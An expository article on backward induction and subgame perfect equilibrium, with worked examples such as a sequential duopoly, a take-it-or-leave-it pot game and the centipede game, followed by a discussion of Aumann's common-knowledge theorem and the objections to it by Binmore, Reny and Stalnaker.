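# Backward induction, subgame perfection and the choice among equilibria in subgames

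## Games played in stages: moves, strategies and subgames

Backward induction is a method for predicting play in a game where the players move in turn. One first works out what the last player to move would do, then what the player before them would do given that choice, and so on back to the opening move. Subgame perfect equilibrium extends the idea to games in which some of the moves are simultaneous. Both belong to non-cooperative game theory, which deals with players who cannot communicate, or who can communicate but cannot sign binding contracts (Bonanno, 2015). Competing firms are a common example, since antitrust law forbids them to agree on prices or output.

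Ann runs one such firm and Bob runs another, and each can produce a high or a low output. Ann decides first, and Bob sees her decision before he makes his own. Battigalli (2026), in *Backward Induction and Subgame Perfect Equilibrium*, lecture slides from Bocconi University, calls this game the sequential duopoly (a duopoly is a market with two sellers). Its payoffs are as follows, with Ann's first.

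| | Bob: Left (low output) | Bob: Right (high output) |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: Up (high output)** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann: Down (low output)** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |

Each firm does best when it produces a lot and the other produces little. If both produce a lot, both get their worst result. Ann chooses first and Bob responds after observing her choice, so Ann is the leader and Bob is the follower.

### The tree, the payoffs and what the players know

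A game tree shows the order of moves, which the table leaves out. It starts at a single point, or node, where Ann chooses between two branches, Up and Down. Each leads to a node where Bob chooses between two more branches, Left and Right. The tree therefore has four endpoints, each with a pair of payoffs. Osborne (2004), in *Extensive Games with Perfect Information*, defines the same object by listing the players, every complete sequence of actions that could occur, a rule for who moves after each incomplete sequence, and each player's preferences over the complete sequences. The available actions don't need to be listed separately, because the sequences already include them. For example, Bob can choose Left or Right after Up because Up-Left and Up-Right are both possible sequences.

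A payoff represents how a player ranks an outcome, taking into account everything the player cares about, including fairness and spite as well as money. In the British television show *Golden Balls*, two contestants secretly choose whether to split or steal a prize. If both split, they share it; if only one steals, that contestant takes everything; if both steal, neither gets anything. Stealing never earns less than splitting, but Bonanno points out that this is enough to make stealing rational only for someone who cares about nothing except their own winnings. A contestant who would rather share than win at the other's expense ranks the outcomes differently and may have good reason to split. In the duopoly, only the order of the payoffs matters, so multiplying all of Ann's by ten leaves the game unchanged. Their sizes matter when players must weigh uncertain outcomes against each other.

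A game has complete information when every player knows its rules and everyone's payoffs. It has perfect information when players move one at a time and each sees every earlier move. The sequential duopoly has both.

Information is incomplete when a player does not know another player's payoffs. In the *Award ceremony speech* for the 1994 Nobel prize in economics, Mäler gave the example of a government that wants to deregulate a firm but does not know the firm's costs, which the management knows. Information can also be complete but imperfect. If Ann and Bob choose their outputs at the same time, both still know the whole payoff table, so information is complete, but Bob no longer sees Ann's move. The tree for this version is the same, except that Bob's two nodes are in one information set, a set of nodes that the player who moves there cannot tell apart.

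The timing of moves matters only if later players learn something about earlier choices. Bonanno describes a professor who prints an exam on white and pink paper and may or may not have made the two versions different. A student tempted to copy from a neighbour decides well after the professor, but knows no more about the professor's choice than if they had decided at the same time.

Many economic models mix the two kinds of move. In his Nobel lecture, *Multistage Game Models and Delay Supergames*, the German economist Reinhard Selten (1994) discussed games in which players choose simultaneously at each stage, knowing all that happened at earlier stages. In one of his examples, from David Kreps and José Scheinkman, two firms first choose their production capacities and then compete on price. Selten added that the stages need not be in chronological order. Capacity comes first in that model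 because it is the longer-term decision, which firms take as fixed when they set prices.

### Why a strategy covers points that play never reaches

A strategy is a plan that names an action at every point where the player might have to move. Ann moves once, so she has two strategies, Up and Down. Bob also moves only once in any play of the game, but his plan must cover both of Ann's possible moves, so he has four strategies: always Left; always Right; Left after Up and Right after Down; and Right after Up and Left after Down. A strategy profile is one strategy for each player.

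So far this is what anyone would tell an agent playing on their behalf. But the definition also requires an action at points that the player's own plan rules out, and Osborne concedes that "strategy" is an odd word for this. One of his examples shows why game theorists accept this definition. Player 1 can stop at once, with payoffs (2, 0), where player 1's payoff is listed first, or continue. Player 2 can then end the game at (3, 1) or hand the move back to player 1, who chooses between (1, 2) and (0, 0).

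Whether player 1 should stop depends on what player 2 would do next, which depends on what player 2 expects player 1 to do at the final move. At that move, player 1 would choose (1, 2) over (0, 0). Player 2 would therefore hand the move back, to get 2 instead of 1. Player 1 would then get 1 by continuing, so stopping, which pays 2, is better. If player 1 were instead to choose (0, 0) at the final move, player 2 would settle for (3, 1), and player 1 should continue. The best opening move thus depends on a final action that player 1 never gets to take after stopping, and a plan that left this action blank would leave out the reason for stopping.

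The same goes for the duopoly. Whether Ann does well to choose Down depends on what Bob would have done after Up.

### A threat Bob would not carry out

A Nash equilibrium is a strategy profile in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. In symbols, write *s*\* for the profile, *s*\*₋ᵢ for the strategies of everyone except player *i*, and *u*ᵢ for player *i*'s payoff. Then *s*\* is a Nash equilibrium if

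*u*ᵢ(*s*\*) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ, *s*\*₋ᵢ)

for every player *i* and every strategy *r*ᵢ that player *i* could use instead. To find the equilibria of the duopoly, set Ann's two strategies against Bob's four.

| | Left always | Left after Up, Right after Down | Right after Up, Left after Down | Right always |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 3, 1 | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Down** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |

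Leaving aside strategies that randomise, three of the eight cells are Nash equilibria. In two of them, Ann chooses Up and Bob plays the strategy in the first or second column. In the third, at the bottom right, Ann chooses Down and Bob plays Right always.

That pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium because neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Ann gets 1, but if she switched to Up, Bob would play Right under his strategy and she would get 0. Bob gets 3, his highest payoff anywhere in the game.

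But this Nash equilibrium depends on a threat that Bob would not carry out. Ann chooses Down because Bob plans to answer Up with Right. He is threatening that if she produces a lot, he will too, and both will suffer. Once Ann has chosen Up, however, Bob gets 1 from Left and 0 from Right, so he chooses Left. Ann knows his payoffs and can predict this, so she should choose Up and collect 3. The threat survives in the Nash equilibrium only because planning to play Right does not lower Bob's payoff if he never has to do it.

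If Bob would carry out the threat from anger, because he enjoys punishing Ann, then his payoff from Up-Right is not 0, and the payoffs in this tree are not his. He might also carry it out to protect a reputation, but a reputation is worth protecting only if there are later encounters, and this tree has none. If Bob could commit himself before Ann moves, that would be a different game with an extra move at the start. Osborne makes this point about an established firm that threatens to fight any newcomer. If the firm could commit itself to fighting, the newcomer would stay out. Announcing that it will fight does not commit the firm, because once the newcomer has entered, the firm's only incentive is to give way.

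Osborne also asks how Ann could have come to expect Right after Up. A common defence of Nash equilibrium is that people learn from experience how others behave. If Ann always chooses Down, she never sees Bob's reply to Up, so she can't learn it this way. If she sometimes chooses Up, by mistake or as an experiment, she will see his reply. But Bob does better with Left when she chooses Up, so he would not keep replying with Right.

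### Subgames and Selten's definition

Ruling out such threats in general requires a way to examine the part of the game where Bob would have to carry out his. A subgame is the part of a game that follows a point known to all players and can be played as a game in its own right. Under Bonanno's exact conditions, a subgame begins at a single node that the player moving there can identify, includes everything that can follow from that node, and keeps together any nodes that a player cannot tell apart. By convention, the whole game also counts as a subgame. The sequential duopoly therefore has three subgames: the whole game, the part after Up and the part after Down.

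Not every node starts a subgame. In a card game of Bonanno's, the first player picks a red or black card and shows it to the second. The second player then announces a colour, truthfully or not, to a third, who has not seen the card and must guess its colour. The second player knows which node the game is at, but the node reached when the card is red still does not begin a subgame. A third player who hears "red" cannot tell whether the card is red or the second player is lying about a black one, and only the first possibility lies below that node. If that part of the tree were played separately, the third player would know that the card is red, but in the full game the third player does not know this. The simultaneous duopoly has no smaller subgames either, since Bob cannot tell which of his two nodes he is at.

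A subgame perfect equilibrium is a strategy profile that is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. In the duopoly, only Bob moves after Up, so equilibrium in that subgame requires him to take his better action, Left. "Ann Down, Bob always Right" fails because his plan to play Right after Up is an empty threat. "Ann Up, Bob always Left" fails because Bob would get 3 from Right after Down and only 2 from Left, so his plan to play Left there is an empty promise. This leaves one profile, in which Ann chooses Up and Bob plans Left after Up and Right after Down. Play is the same as under "Ann Up, Bob always Left", since Ann chooses Up and Bob replies Left in both.

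The extra requirement matters only in parts of the game that are not reached when the players follow their strategies. If Bob could gain by changing his plan at a point that is reached, he could also gain by adopting the changed plan from the start, so the original profile would not be a Nash equilibrium.

Selten introduced subgame perfectness in a paper published in German in 1965. In *Biographical*, a short memoir for the Nobel Foundation, he recalled running experiments in the early 1960s on a market with a few sellers in which demand responded slowly. The full model was too hard to analyse, so he solved a simpler version and found an equilibrium that seemed natural. The game had many other equilibria, and he defined subgame perfectness to distinguish his own from the rest. He did not suspect that later writers would cite the paper almost exclusively for that definition.

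Selten (1973), in *A simple model of imperfect competition*, restated the requirement and explained the reason for it. An equilibrium that fails it may prescribe "absurd modes of behavior" in a subgame that earlier choices keep the players from reaching. If the players got there by mistake, some of them would want to do something else. Selten first called an equilibrium that meets the requirement simply "perfect". A year later, in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, he judged the word premature, because problems with unreached parts of a game remained, and introduced the name "subgame perfect". The card game illustrates the difficulty. It has no subgame smaller than itself, so all of its Nash equilibria are therefore subgame perfect.

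A game can also have more than one subgame perfect equilibrium. Ann knows what to expect because each subgame in which Bob moves has exactly one equilibrium. In another of Battigalli's games, the first player can take a guaranteed payoff of 2 or enter a simultaneous-move game with two equilibria, one worth 3 to that player and the other worth 1. Entering is subgame perfect if the players would then play the equilibrium worth 3, and so is taking the 2 if they would play the one worth 1. When a subgame has more than one equilibrium, the definition does not determine which one the first mover should expect.

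## How backward induction works

The sequential duopoly has only one subgame perfect equilibrium. So does every game with perfect information and finitely many possible plays, as long as the player moving at each node has a single best action given how play will continue. Backward induction finds that equilibrium. If some players have tied best actions, it finds every subgame perfect equilibrium in pure strategies, where players never randomise.

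### From the last move to the first

The length of a subgame is the number of moves in its longest possible play. In the duopoly, Bob's two subgames have length 1 and the whole game has length 2. Backward induction starts with the subgames of length 1, then moves to those of length 2, and so on up to the whole game. At the opening node of each subgame, we write down the action that the player moving there will take and the resulting payoff to every player. That list of payoffs is the value of the node.

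Write *V*ⱼ(*h*) for the value of node *h* to player *j*, and (*h*, *a*) for the node that action *a* leads to from *h*. At an endpoint the value is simply the payoff, *u*ⱼ. Now take a subgame of length *k* + 1 that begins at *h*, and suppose one already has the values for all shorter subgames. Every action at *h* leads to an endpoint or to a shorter subgame, so each (*h*, *a*) has a value. If player *i* moves at *h*, then

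*s*(*h*) = an action *a* that makes *V*ᵢ(*h*, *a*) as large as possible,

*V*ⱼ(*h*) = *V*ⱼ(*h*, *s*(*h*)) for every player *j*.

Player *i* compares only their own values, but the procedure must also record the other players' values, because anyone who moves earlier may need them.

Some games also contain chance moves, such as the roll of a die. Nobody chooses at such a node, so its value is the average of the values that follow, weighted by their probabilities:

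*V*ⱼ(*h*) = Σₐ *f*(*a* | *h*) *V*ⱼ(*h*, *a*),

where *f*(*a* | *h*) is the probability of *a* at *h*. Osborne and Rubinstein (2005), in *Extensive Games and Subgame Perfect Equilibrium*, require chance moves to be independent of one another. If an early roll carried information about a later one, the description of a subgame that starts between them would leave that information out.

### Take it or leave it

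Battigalli illustrates the procedure with a game in which a pot of money starts empty and grows by €1 at each of three stages. Ann moves at stages 1 and 3, and Bob moves at stage 2. Whoever moves can take the whole pot, which ends the game, or leave it. If Ann leaves it at stage 3, Bob gets the €3. The table gives payoffs in euros, with Ann's first, and starts with the last stage because the calculation begins there.

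| Stage | Mover | Value of taking | Value of leaving | Choice | Value of the node |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Ann | 3, 0 | 0, 3 | Take | 3, 0 |
| 2 | Bob | 0, 2 | 3, 0 | Take | 0, 2 |
| 1 | Ann | 1, 0 | 0, 2 | Take | 1, 0 |

At stage 3, Ann compares 3 with 0 and takes the pot, so the value of that node is (3, 0). At stage 2, Bob would therefore get 0 by leaving the pot and 2 by taking it, so he takes it. At stage 1, Ann would get 1 by taking the pot and 0 by leaving it, so she takes it. In the full solution, Ann takes at stages 1 and 3 and Bob takes at stage 2. The game therefore ends at stage 1, and Ann gets €1.

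If Bob left the pot at stage 2, Ann could finish with €3, and Bob would be no worse off, since he also gets nothing when Ann takes the first euro. But at stage 2 Bob can take €2, so Ann can't count on him to leave it. The result is the same in a longer game. With a hundred stages, whoever moves last would take the pot, so the player before would take it first. The same reasoning applies at every earlier stage, so Ann still takes the first euro.

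A chance move can change her choice. Suppose that when Ann leaves the first euro, someone tosses a coin. On heads Bob gets his turn as before, and on tails Ann receives €3 immediately. Heads is worth nothing to her and tails is worth €3, so leaving the euro is worth €1.50 on average. That is more than the €1 she gets by taking it, so she should leave it. If Ann dislikes risk, so that €3 is worth only 1.8 to her on a scale where €1 is worth 1, leaving is worth 0.9 and she should take the euro.

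### The one-deviation principle

At every node, backward induction selects the mover's best action, assuming that everyone, including the mover, follows the plan from then on. Subgame perfection also requires that no player can gain in any subgame by changing any combination of actions at once. A player with ten nodes and two actions at each has 1,024 strategies, so checking them all would be slow.

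The one-deviation principle makes it unnecessary to check every alternative strategy. In a finite game with perfect information, a strategy profile is a subgame perfect equilibrium if and only if no player who moves first in a subgame could gain by changing that first action alone. Ray's *More on The One-Shot Deviation Principle* traces the idea to David Blackwell, who formulated it in 1965 for a single person making a series of decisions. It carries over to games because each player faces a one-person problem when the other players' strategies are held fixed.

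It is important to check single changes of action in every subgame, because checking them only from the start of the game can miss a profitable combination of changes. Suppose that in take it or leave it Bob plans to leave the pot, and Ann plans to take the first euro but to leave the €3 if she ever gets to stage 3. She gets 1. If she changes only her first action she gets 0, and if she changes only her last action she still gets 1, because play stops before stage 3. Changing both would give her 3. In the subgame that begins at stage 3, however, changing only her last action from leaving to taking raises her payoff from 0 to 3.

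One half of the principle is immediate: if no player can gain from any change of strategy in any subgame, then no player can gain from a single change. Osborne and Rubinstein prove the other half by contradiction. Let *s* be a profile in which no single change benefits the player who makes it in any subgame, and suppose that player *i* could still gain in some subgame by switching strategies. Of the strategies that give *i* a gain there, let *r* be one that differs from *i*'s original strategy at the fewest nodes. Because the game is finite, there is a node *h* where the two strategies differ for the last time. From *h* onwards, *r* makes only a single change, which by assumption does not benefit *i*.

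Player *i* can therefore return to the original action at *h* without losing anything. If play reaches *h*, the original action does at least as well, and if play never reaches *h*, the action there doesn't affect the payoff. If *r* differs from the original strategy only at *h*, this change restores the original strategy, so *r* was not profitable after all. Otherwise, the resulting strategy is still profitable but differs from the original at one node fewer than *r* does, which contradicts the choice of *r*. So no profitable switch exists.

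Backward induction therefore yields a subgame perfect equilibrium. *V*ᵢ(*h*, *a*) is the payoff player *i* gets by choosing *a* at *h* and following the plan afterwards. Since *s*(*h*) maximizes this payoff, no player can gain by changing a single action at any node. By the one-shot deviation principle, no player can gain by changing several actions either.

The proof relies on there being a last point where two plans differ, and in an infinite game there may be none. Suppose one player can stop or continue in every period, forever. Stopping at any time gives a payoff of 0, and never stopping gives 1. If the player plans to stop at every chance, changing that plan in one period, or in any finite number of periods, still gives 0 because the player eventually stops, even though continuing forever would give 1.

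Ray excludes such cases mainly by a continuity condition, under which events far enough in the future can change the payoff only slightly. If an infinite series of changes brings a gain, cutting it off after finitely many moves then keeps most of the gain, so the finite argument applies again. Sums of discounted payoffs, in which later amounts count for less, meet the condition. Without this condition, single and multiple changes need separate treatment. *On the existence of weak subgame perfect equilibria* (2016) calls a profile "very weak" if it is safe against single changes and "weak" if it is safe against any finite number of them. The plan of always stopping is an equilibrium in both senses but is not subgame perfect.

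### Existence, uniqueness and ties

In a finite game, the player moving at each decision node has finitely many actions, so at least one is optimal and backward induction can always continue to the start of the game. Every finite game with perfect information therefore has a subgame perfect equilibrium in pure strategies. This also holds for games with chance moves, because each player's payoff at a chance node is the expected value of the payoffs that follow.

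The result fails without perfect information. In Matching Pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. Player 1 wins if the sides match and player 2 wins if they don't. When both show their coins at the same time, there is no Nash equilibrium in pure strategies, because the loser would always have done better to show the other side. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (Apt and Simon, 2022) also works out the version in which player 1 goes first. Player 2 then shows the opposite side and wins. Player 1 loses either way, so there are two subgame perfect equilibria, one in which player 1 shows heads and one in which player 1 shows tails.

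Uniqueness thus depends on ties, but many ties do not affect it. In take it or leave it, Bob gets 0 whether Ann takes the pot at stage 1 or at stage 3, but this tie is harmless because Ann makes that choice. Battigalli's condition of no relevant ties makes the distinction exact. It requires that, for any two different endpoints *z* and *z*′, the player *i* who moves at the node where the paths to them split is not indifferent between them, so *u*ᵢ(*z*) ≠ *u*ᵢ(*z*′).

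The game "Take it or leave it" meets the condition. Ann's first move is a choice between an outcome worth 1 to her and outcomes worth 0, 3 and 0. Bob chooses between an outcome worth 2 to him and outcomes worth 0 and 3, and Ann's last choice is between 3 and 0. Apt and Simon use the same name for a stricter condition, which requires the player who moves at a node to have a different payoff at every endpoint that can follow it. The game doesn't meet this stricter condition, because two of the outcomes that can follow Ann's first move are worth 0 to her. It still has a unique equilibrium, so the stricter condition is sufficient for uniqueness but not necessary.

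To prove uniqueness for a game without chance moves, suppose that every subgame shorter than the one beginning at *h* has exactly one subgame perfect equilibrium. Each action at *h* then leads to one endpoint. The paths to any two of these endpoints split at *h*, so the player who moves there strictly prefers one to the other, and exactly one action is best. A subgame perfect equilibrium must use that action and follow the only equilibrium of each shorter subgame, so the subgame beginning at *h* also has exactly one. The argument starts at the endpoints, where no choices remain, and works up to the whole game.

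If the game has chance moves, the condition must also cover expected values. A player who can either take 1 for certain or toss a coin for 0 or 2 may be indifferent even though the three possible payoffs differ.

Relevant ties can produce several equilibria, and backward induction can reach each of them. To reach a given pure subgame perfect equilibrium, one breaks every tie in favour of the action that the equilibrium prescribes. At the last moves, the prescribed action must be among the best, or the mover could gain by changing it. The procedure can therefore select it, and the resulting values match the equilibrium's payoffs from there on. The same reasoning applies one step earlier, and so on back to the first move, until the whole equilibrium is rebuilt. Apt and Simon combine this result with its converse in one theorem: the possible runs of backward induction yield exactly the pure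 subgame perfect equilibria.

How a late tie is broken can change what an earlier player should do, so different runs of backward induction may end in very different outcomes. But Apt and Simon show that all subgame perfect equilibria give the same payoffs if, whenever one player is indifferent between two strategies given what the others do, everyone else is indifferent too. Two-player games of pure conflict meet this condition, since whatever is better for one player is worse for the other. Chess, for example, may have a huge number of subgame perfect equilibria because many different moves can lead to the same result, but all of these equilibria end in the same result.

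### What Zermelo proved about chess

The German mathematician Ernst Zermelo did not use backward induction in his 1913 paper on chess, although textbooks often credit him with the method. His version of chess has finitely many positions but no rule against endless repetition, so a game can go on forever, and he counted an endless game as a draw. Such a game need not have a last move to start from. Schwalbe and Walker (1997) translated the paper into English in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory* and found that most modern accounts of it are at least partly wrong.

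Zermelo wanted to define a winning position without referring to a "perfect player". By his definition, White has a winning position if there is a set of continuations that covers every reply Black could make and always ends in a win for White within some number of moves. If no such set exists, a similar test shows whether White can put off defeat forever. If White can't do that either, Black can force a win. These tests are the basis of what people now call Zermelo's theorem, that either one side can force a win or both can force at least a draw.

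Zermelo was more interested in how long a win takes, and argued that it never needs more moves than there are positions. If a position came up twice on the way to a win, White could have won sooner by playing the first time as on the second. In 1927 the Hungarian mathematician Dénes König objected that this assumes Black would also play the same way both times. Zermelo then supplied a new proof in an appendix to König's paper. Soon afterwards László Kalmár, also Hungarian, showed that Zermelo's original idea could work after all, by proving that a player who can force a win can do so without repeating a position. Kalmár also clearly stated the theorem now named after Zermelo.

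According to Schwalbe and Walker, the first proof by backward induction seems to be in John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). *Well-Founded Extensive Games with Perfect Information* (2021) outlines the proof. Backward induction shows that chess has an equilibrium, and the minimax theorem, a result about games of pure conflict, then implies that all its equilibria have the same payoffs. Those payoffs must represent a win for White, a win for Black or a draw.

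In 1953 Harold Kuhn extended the existence result beyond games of pure conflict. Kuhn's theorem is that every finite game with perfect information has a Nash equilibrium in pure strategies, for any number of players and any payoffs. Kuhn built the equilibrium by backward induction, so his proof also establishes that a subgame perfect equilibrium exists, as *Acyclicity of Preferences, Nash Equilibria, and Subgame Perfect Equilibria* (2007) points out, although Selten had not yet defined subgame perfection. According to Schwalbe and Walker, Kuhn's paper was the first to mention Zermelo in connection with induction.

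### The cost of the calculation

Backward induction visits each node and branch once, so the work grows in proportion to the size of the tree. Different parts of the tree don't affect one another until they meet, so a computer can work on them in parallel. Finding every equilibrium can take much longer. For example, twenty separate two-way ties among the last moves can be broken in more than a million ways.

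If a game of chess ends in a draw once a position has occurred three times, chess is finite, and a single pass of backward induction would show whether White can force a win, Black can, or neither can. But the tree is far too large. White has 20 possible first moves and Black has 20 replies to each, so there are 400 sequences after one move each. Even if the players had only ten options at every turn, a game of forty moves each would have 10⁸⁰ endpoints. Many sequences lead to the same position, so a program can save work by storing the result for each position, but the number of distinct positions is still enormous.

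Zermelo called the number of continuations in chess a "practically insurmountable obstacle" to exact analysis. He left open whether the starting position is a win for either side. In 2004 Osborne wrote that the answer was still unknown, although experience suggested that Black cannot force a win.

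## What backward induction assumes about the players, and how people play

Suppose Ann leaves the first euro in take it or leave it. By backward induction she should have taken it, so Bob must move at a point that rational play never reaches. Whether he should take the €2 depends on what Ann would do with the €3. By backward induction he should expect her to take it, since that is better for her, but she has just turned down the better action once. If Bob thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that she would leave the €3 as well, he does better on average by leaving the €2. A rational Ann who anticipated this could leave the first euro on purpose and collect €3 at the end. If Bob suspects this, he should take the €2.

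Most of the debate about this puzzle concerns the centipede game, which Robert Rosenthal introduced in 1981. Two players take turns choosing whether to stop or continue. A player who continues loses a little if the other then stops, but both gain if the game goes on long enough. These are the payoffs in a version with four moves.

| How the game ends | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stops at move 1 | 2 | 1 |
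| Bob stops at move 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Ann stops at move 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Bob stops at move 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Nobody stops | 6 | 5 |

At move 4 Bob prefers 6 to 5, so he stops. Ann therefore stops at move 3, Bob stops at move 2 and Ann stops at move 1. They get 2 and 1, although both would have done better if the game had reached move 3.

### Aumann's theorem

The best-known defence of backward induction is a theorem in Robert Aumann's *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995). Aumann proved that in finite games with perfect information and no relevant ties, players follow their backward induction strategies if their rationality is common knowledge. Something is common knowledge if every player knows it, every player knows that every player knows it, and so on.

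Its meaning depends on how Aumann defined knowledge and rationality. He described a set of possible states, each of which fixes a strategy for every player. Players know their own strategies and can rule out some of the states, but not necessarily all the false ones. A player knows something if it is true in every state that the player cannot rule out, so nobody can know anything false. Player *i* is rational in a state with strategy profile *s* if, for every node *v* where *i* moves and every alternative strategy *t*,

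not *K*ᵢ[*u*ᵢ(*t*, *s*₋ᵢ | *v*) > *u*ᵢ(*s* | *v*)],

where *K*ᵢ means "player *i* knows that" and *u*ᵢ( · | *v*) is the payoff to *i* when play starts from *v*. In words, there is no node at which the player knows that a different strategy would pay more from there on. This asks little of the players. Someone who strongly suspects that another strategy is better, but does not know it, still counts as rational.

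The proof, which Apt and Simon set out in full, works back from the end of the tree. A player at a last decision node knows the payoffs and their own plan, so they would know if a better action than the planned one were available. A rational player therefore plans the best action. Since rationality is common knowledge, everyone knows this. The player who moves just before therefore knows what would follow each action, and must also plan the best one. The same step repeats back to the opening move. The theorem's premise can be satisfied, since rationality is common knowledge in a model with a single state where everyone follows the backward induction strategy.

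In the centipede game, everyone then knows from the start that Ann will stop at move 1. But the proof relies on her being rational at move 3, which everyone knows she will not reach. Aumann called this requirement substantive rationality, and his critics focused on it.

### The objections, and Aumann's reply

Ken Binmore, who had questioned backward induction in 1987, accepted that Aumann's conclusion follows from his premises but objected that the premises leave out what matters. A rational player stays on the predicted path because of what would happen after leaving it. But leaving it would be evidence of irrationality, which the other players would be foolish to ignore when deciding how to respond. Binmore therefore argued in *Rationality and Backward Induction* that a model of the players must allow for irrational behaviour.

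Binmore's own candidate solution to the three-move centipede game was a different Nash equilibrium. Ann stops at once, and Bob plans to continue with probability 1/3 if he gets to move. With the payoffs in the table, Ann gets 2 by stopping. If she continues, she gets 1 when Bob stops and can take 4 when he continues, which also averages 2, so she is indifferent. If she thought Bob even slightly more likely to continue, she should continue too. This equilibrium is not subgame perfect, because Bob would do better to stop if he were sure that Ann would stop next. Binmore thought that common knowledge of rationality before the game was no reason to reject this equilibrium.

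Philip Reny objected that players cannot keep such knowledge after a surprising move. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* explains the difficulty with a three-move game, and the same reasoning applies to take it or leave it. If Ann is rational, she would take the €3 at stage 3. If Bob is rational and knows that she is, he would take the €2 at stage 2. If Ann knows all this, she takes the first euro. This prediction needs only a few layers of knowledge. If Bob also knows what Ann knows, he can work out that she will take the first euro, so he knows that his turn will never come. If it does come, something he thought he knew was false, so the extra layer of knowledge undermines the prediction that the earlier layers supported.

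Reny (1995), in *Rational Behaviour in Extensive-Form Games*, gave an example in which rationality cannot be common belief throughout every play of the game. He argued that once this belief can break down, departing from subgame perfection can be rational, even if everyone believed in everyone's rationality at the start. Aumann's theorem doesn't conflict with this result, because Aumann assumed common knowledge of rationality only at the start of play, while Reny also required it at every later point.

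The philosopher Robert Stalnaker argued in *Belief revision in games* (1998) that whether a choice is rational depends both on what the player believes and on how the player would revise those beliefs if they turned out to be false. Joseph Halpern illustrated this with a game in which Ann moves first, then Bob, then Ann again. Suppose that stopping gives both players 2 at the first move, 1 at the second and 0 at the third, and that both get 3 if nobody stops. By backward induction, everyone continues.

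But suppose that Ann plans to stop at her first move and would continue at her last, that Bob plans to stop, and that both know all this. Ann is right to stop, because continuing would get her only 1, so Bob never moves. If Ann did continue, Bob would be surprised and might no longer be sure what she would do at her last move. Continuing could then bring him 3 or 0, and since he would not know that this was better than the 1 he gets by stopping, stopping would be rational. Both players would act rationally at every node, given what they would believe if they got there, and this is common knowledge, yet they end up with 2 each instead of 3.

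Aumann would not count Bob's plan as rational, because Bob knows before the game starts that Ann would continue at her last move. Halpern's *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction* shows that Aumann's theorem and Stalnaker's counterexample are both correct. Aumann and Stalnaker differ over what it means that a player would be rational at a node if play reached it. Aumann tests every part of a plan against what the player knows in the actual state, even for nodes the player knows will not be reached, whereas Stalnaker tests each part against what the player would believe if play reached that node.

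Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, replied that the critics' argument was unsound, but also found a way around it for this particular game. He assumed only that players act rationally at the nodes they actually reach, which he called material rationality. Suppose this is common knowledge at the start, and that play could still get past Ann's first move. Take the last node that play could reach, and say it is Ann's at move 3. Bob knows that play will go no further, so when he continues at move 2 he knows that Ann will stop next and he will get 3. He could have had 4 by stopping, so he is irrational at a node he has reached, which contradicts the assumption. A similar contradiction arises wherever the last node is, unless it is the first one, so Ann must stop immediately.

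The timing of Bob's knowledge matters in this proof. In a three-move example of Aumann's, Ann will continue at her first move and stop at her last. Before the game, Bob cannot rule out that she will stop at once but would have continued at her last move. Continuing would then be the better plan for him, so he does not yet know that it is a mistake. He learns which case he is in only when Ann continues. If we judged his plan by what he knew before the game, he would count as rational, and play would go past the first two moves.

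Aumann's second proof avoids Reny's and Stalnaker's objections because it does not depend on what a player would believe after a surprise. But it works only for the centipede game and games like it, and Aumann acknowledged that common knowledge of material rationality does not generally lead to backward induction. Binmore's objection still applies. Ann should continue if she thinks Bob is likely enough to do the same. The theorem rules this out only by assuming that she knows he will not, and real players rarely have knowledge that cannot be wrong.

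### A slip or a plan

For backward induction, it is enough that at every node the players believe everyone will act rationally from then on, believe that everyone believes this, and so on. This is a weaker assumption than common knowledge of rationality at all times. Bob can believe this whatever Ann has done, because it concerns only future play. If she unexpectedly leaves the first euro, he can suppose that she meant to take it and will not make another mistake. Battigalli calls the theory of play based on this assumption continuation rationalizability. It is also known as backward rationalizability, and *Beliefs, Plans and Perceived Intentions in Dynamic Games* (Battigalli and De Vito, 2021) examines its foundations.

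Bob could instead treat the move as deliberate and ask what plan would make it sensible. Battigalli and Siniscalchi (2002) made this idea precise with strong belief. A player strongly believes something if they remain certain of it as long as the moves they have seen are consistent with it. If Bob strongly believes that Ann is rational, he looks for a rational explanation of a surprising move before he concludes that she made a mistake. Strong rationalizability describes how people play when they are rational, strongly believe that the others are rational, strongly believe that the others reason this way too, and so on.

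A four-move game of Battigalli's shows how the two theories differ. Ann and Bob again take turns to stop or continue, with these payoffs:

| How the game ends | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stops at move 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Bob stops at move 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Ann stops at move 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Bob stops at move 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Nobody stops | 4 | 0 |

Under backward induction, Bob would stop at move 4, Ann at move 3 and Bob at move 2, so Ann stops at once and gets 3. Continuation rationalizability gives the same strategies. If Ann continues at move 1, Bob assumes it was a slip and expects her to stop at move 3. He therefore stops at move 2, which gives him 1 instead of 0.

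Now suppose Bob looks for a reason why Ann continued. By continuing, she gave up a guaranteed 3. If she planned to stop at move 3, she could get at most 1, so her move is rational only if she plans to continue again and hopes for the 4 at the end. Bob should then continue at move 2 and stop at move 4, which gets him 2 instead of 1. Ann can foresee this, so she still stops at move 1.

Bob's strategy is therefore different, but the game ends at the same point. Battigalli also considers a weaker theory, initial rationalizability, in which players are sure of one another's rationality only before the game starts. If Ann makes an unexpected move, Bob may believe anything about her. Both of his replies at move 2 therefore remain possible, and Ann again stops at once.

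In every finite game with perfect information and no relevant ties, all strongly rationalizable strategies lead to the backward induction path. This includes Halpern's game. If Ann continues there, she gives up a sure payoff of 2, which makes sense only if she is aiming for 3. Bob should therefore expect her to continue again, and continue himself. The outcome with 2 each depends on Bob doubting Ann's rationality even though her move has a rational explanation. Where a subgame has several equilibria, whether players interpret an unexpected move as a slip or as part of a plan can affect the path as well.

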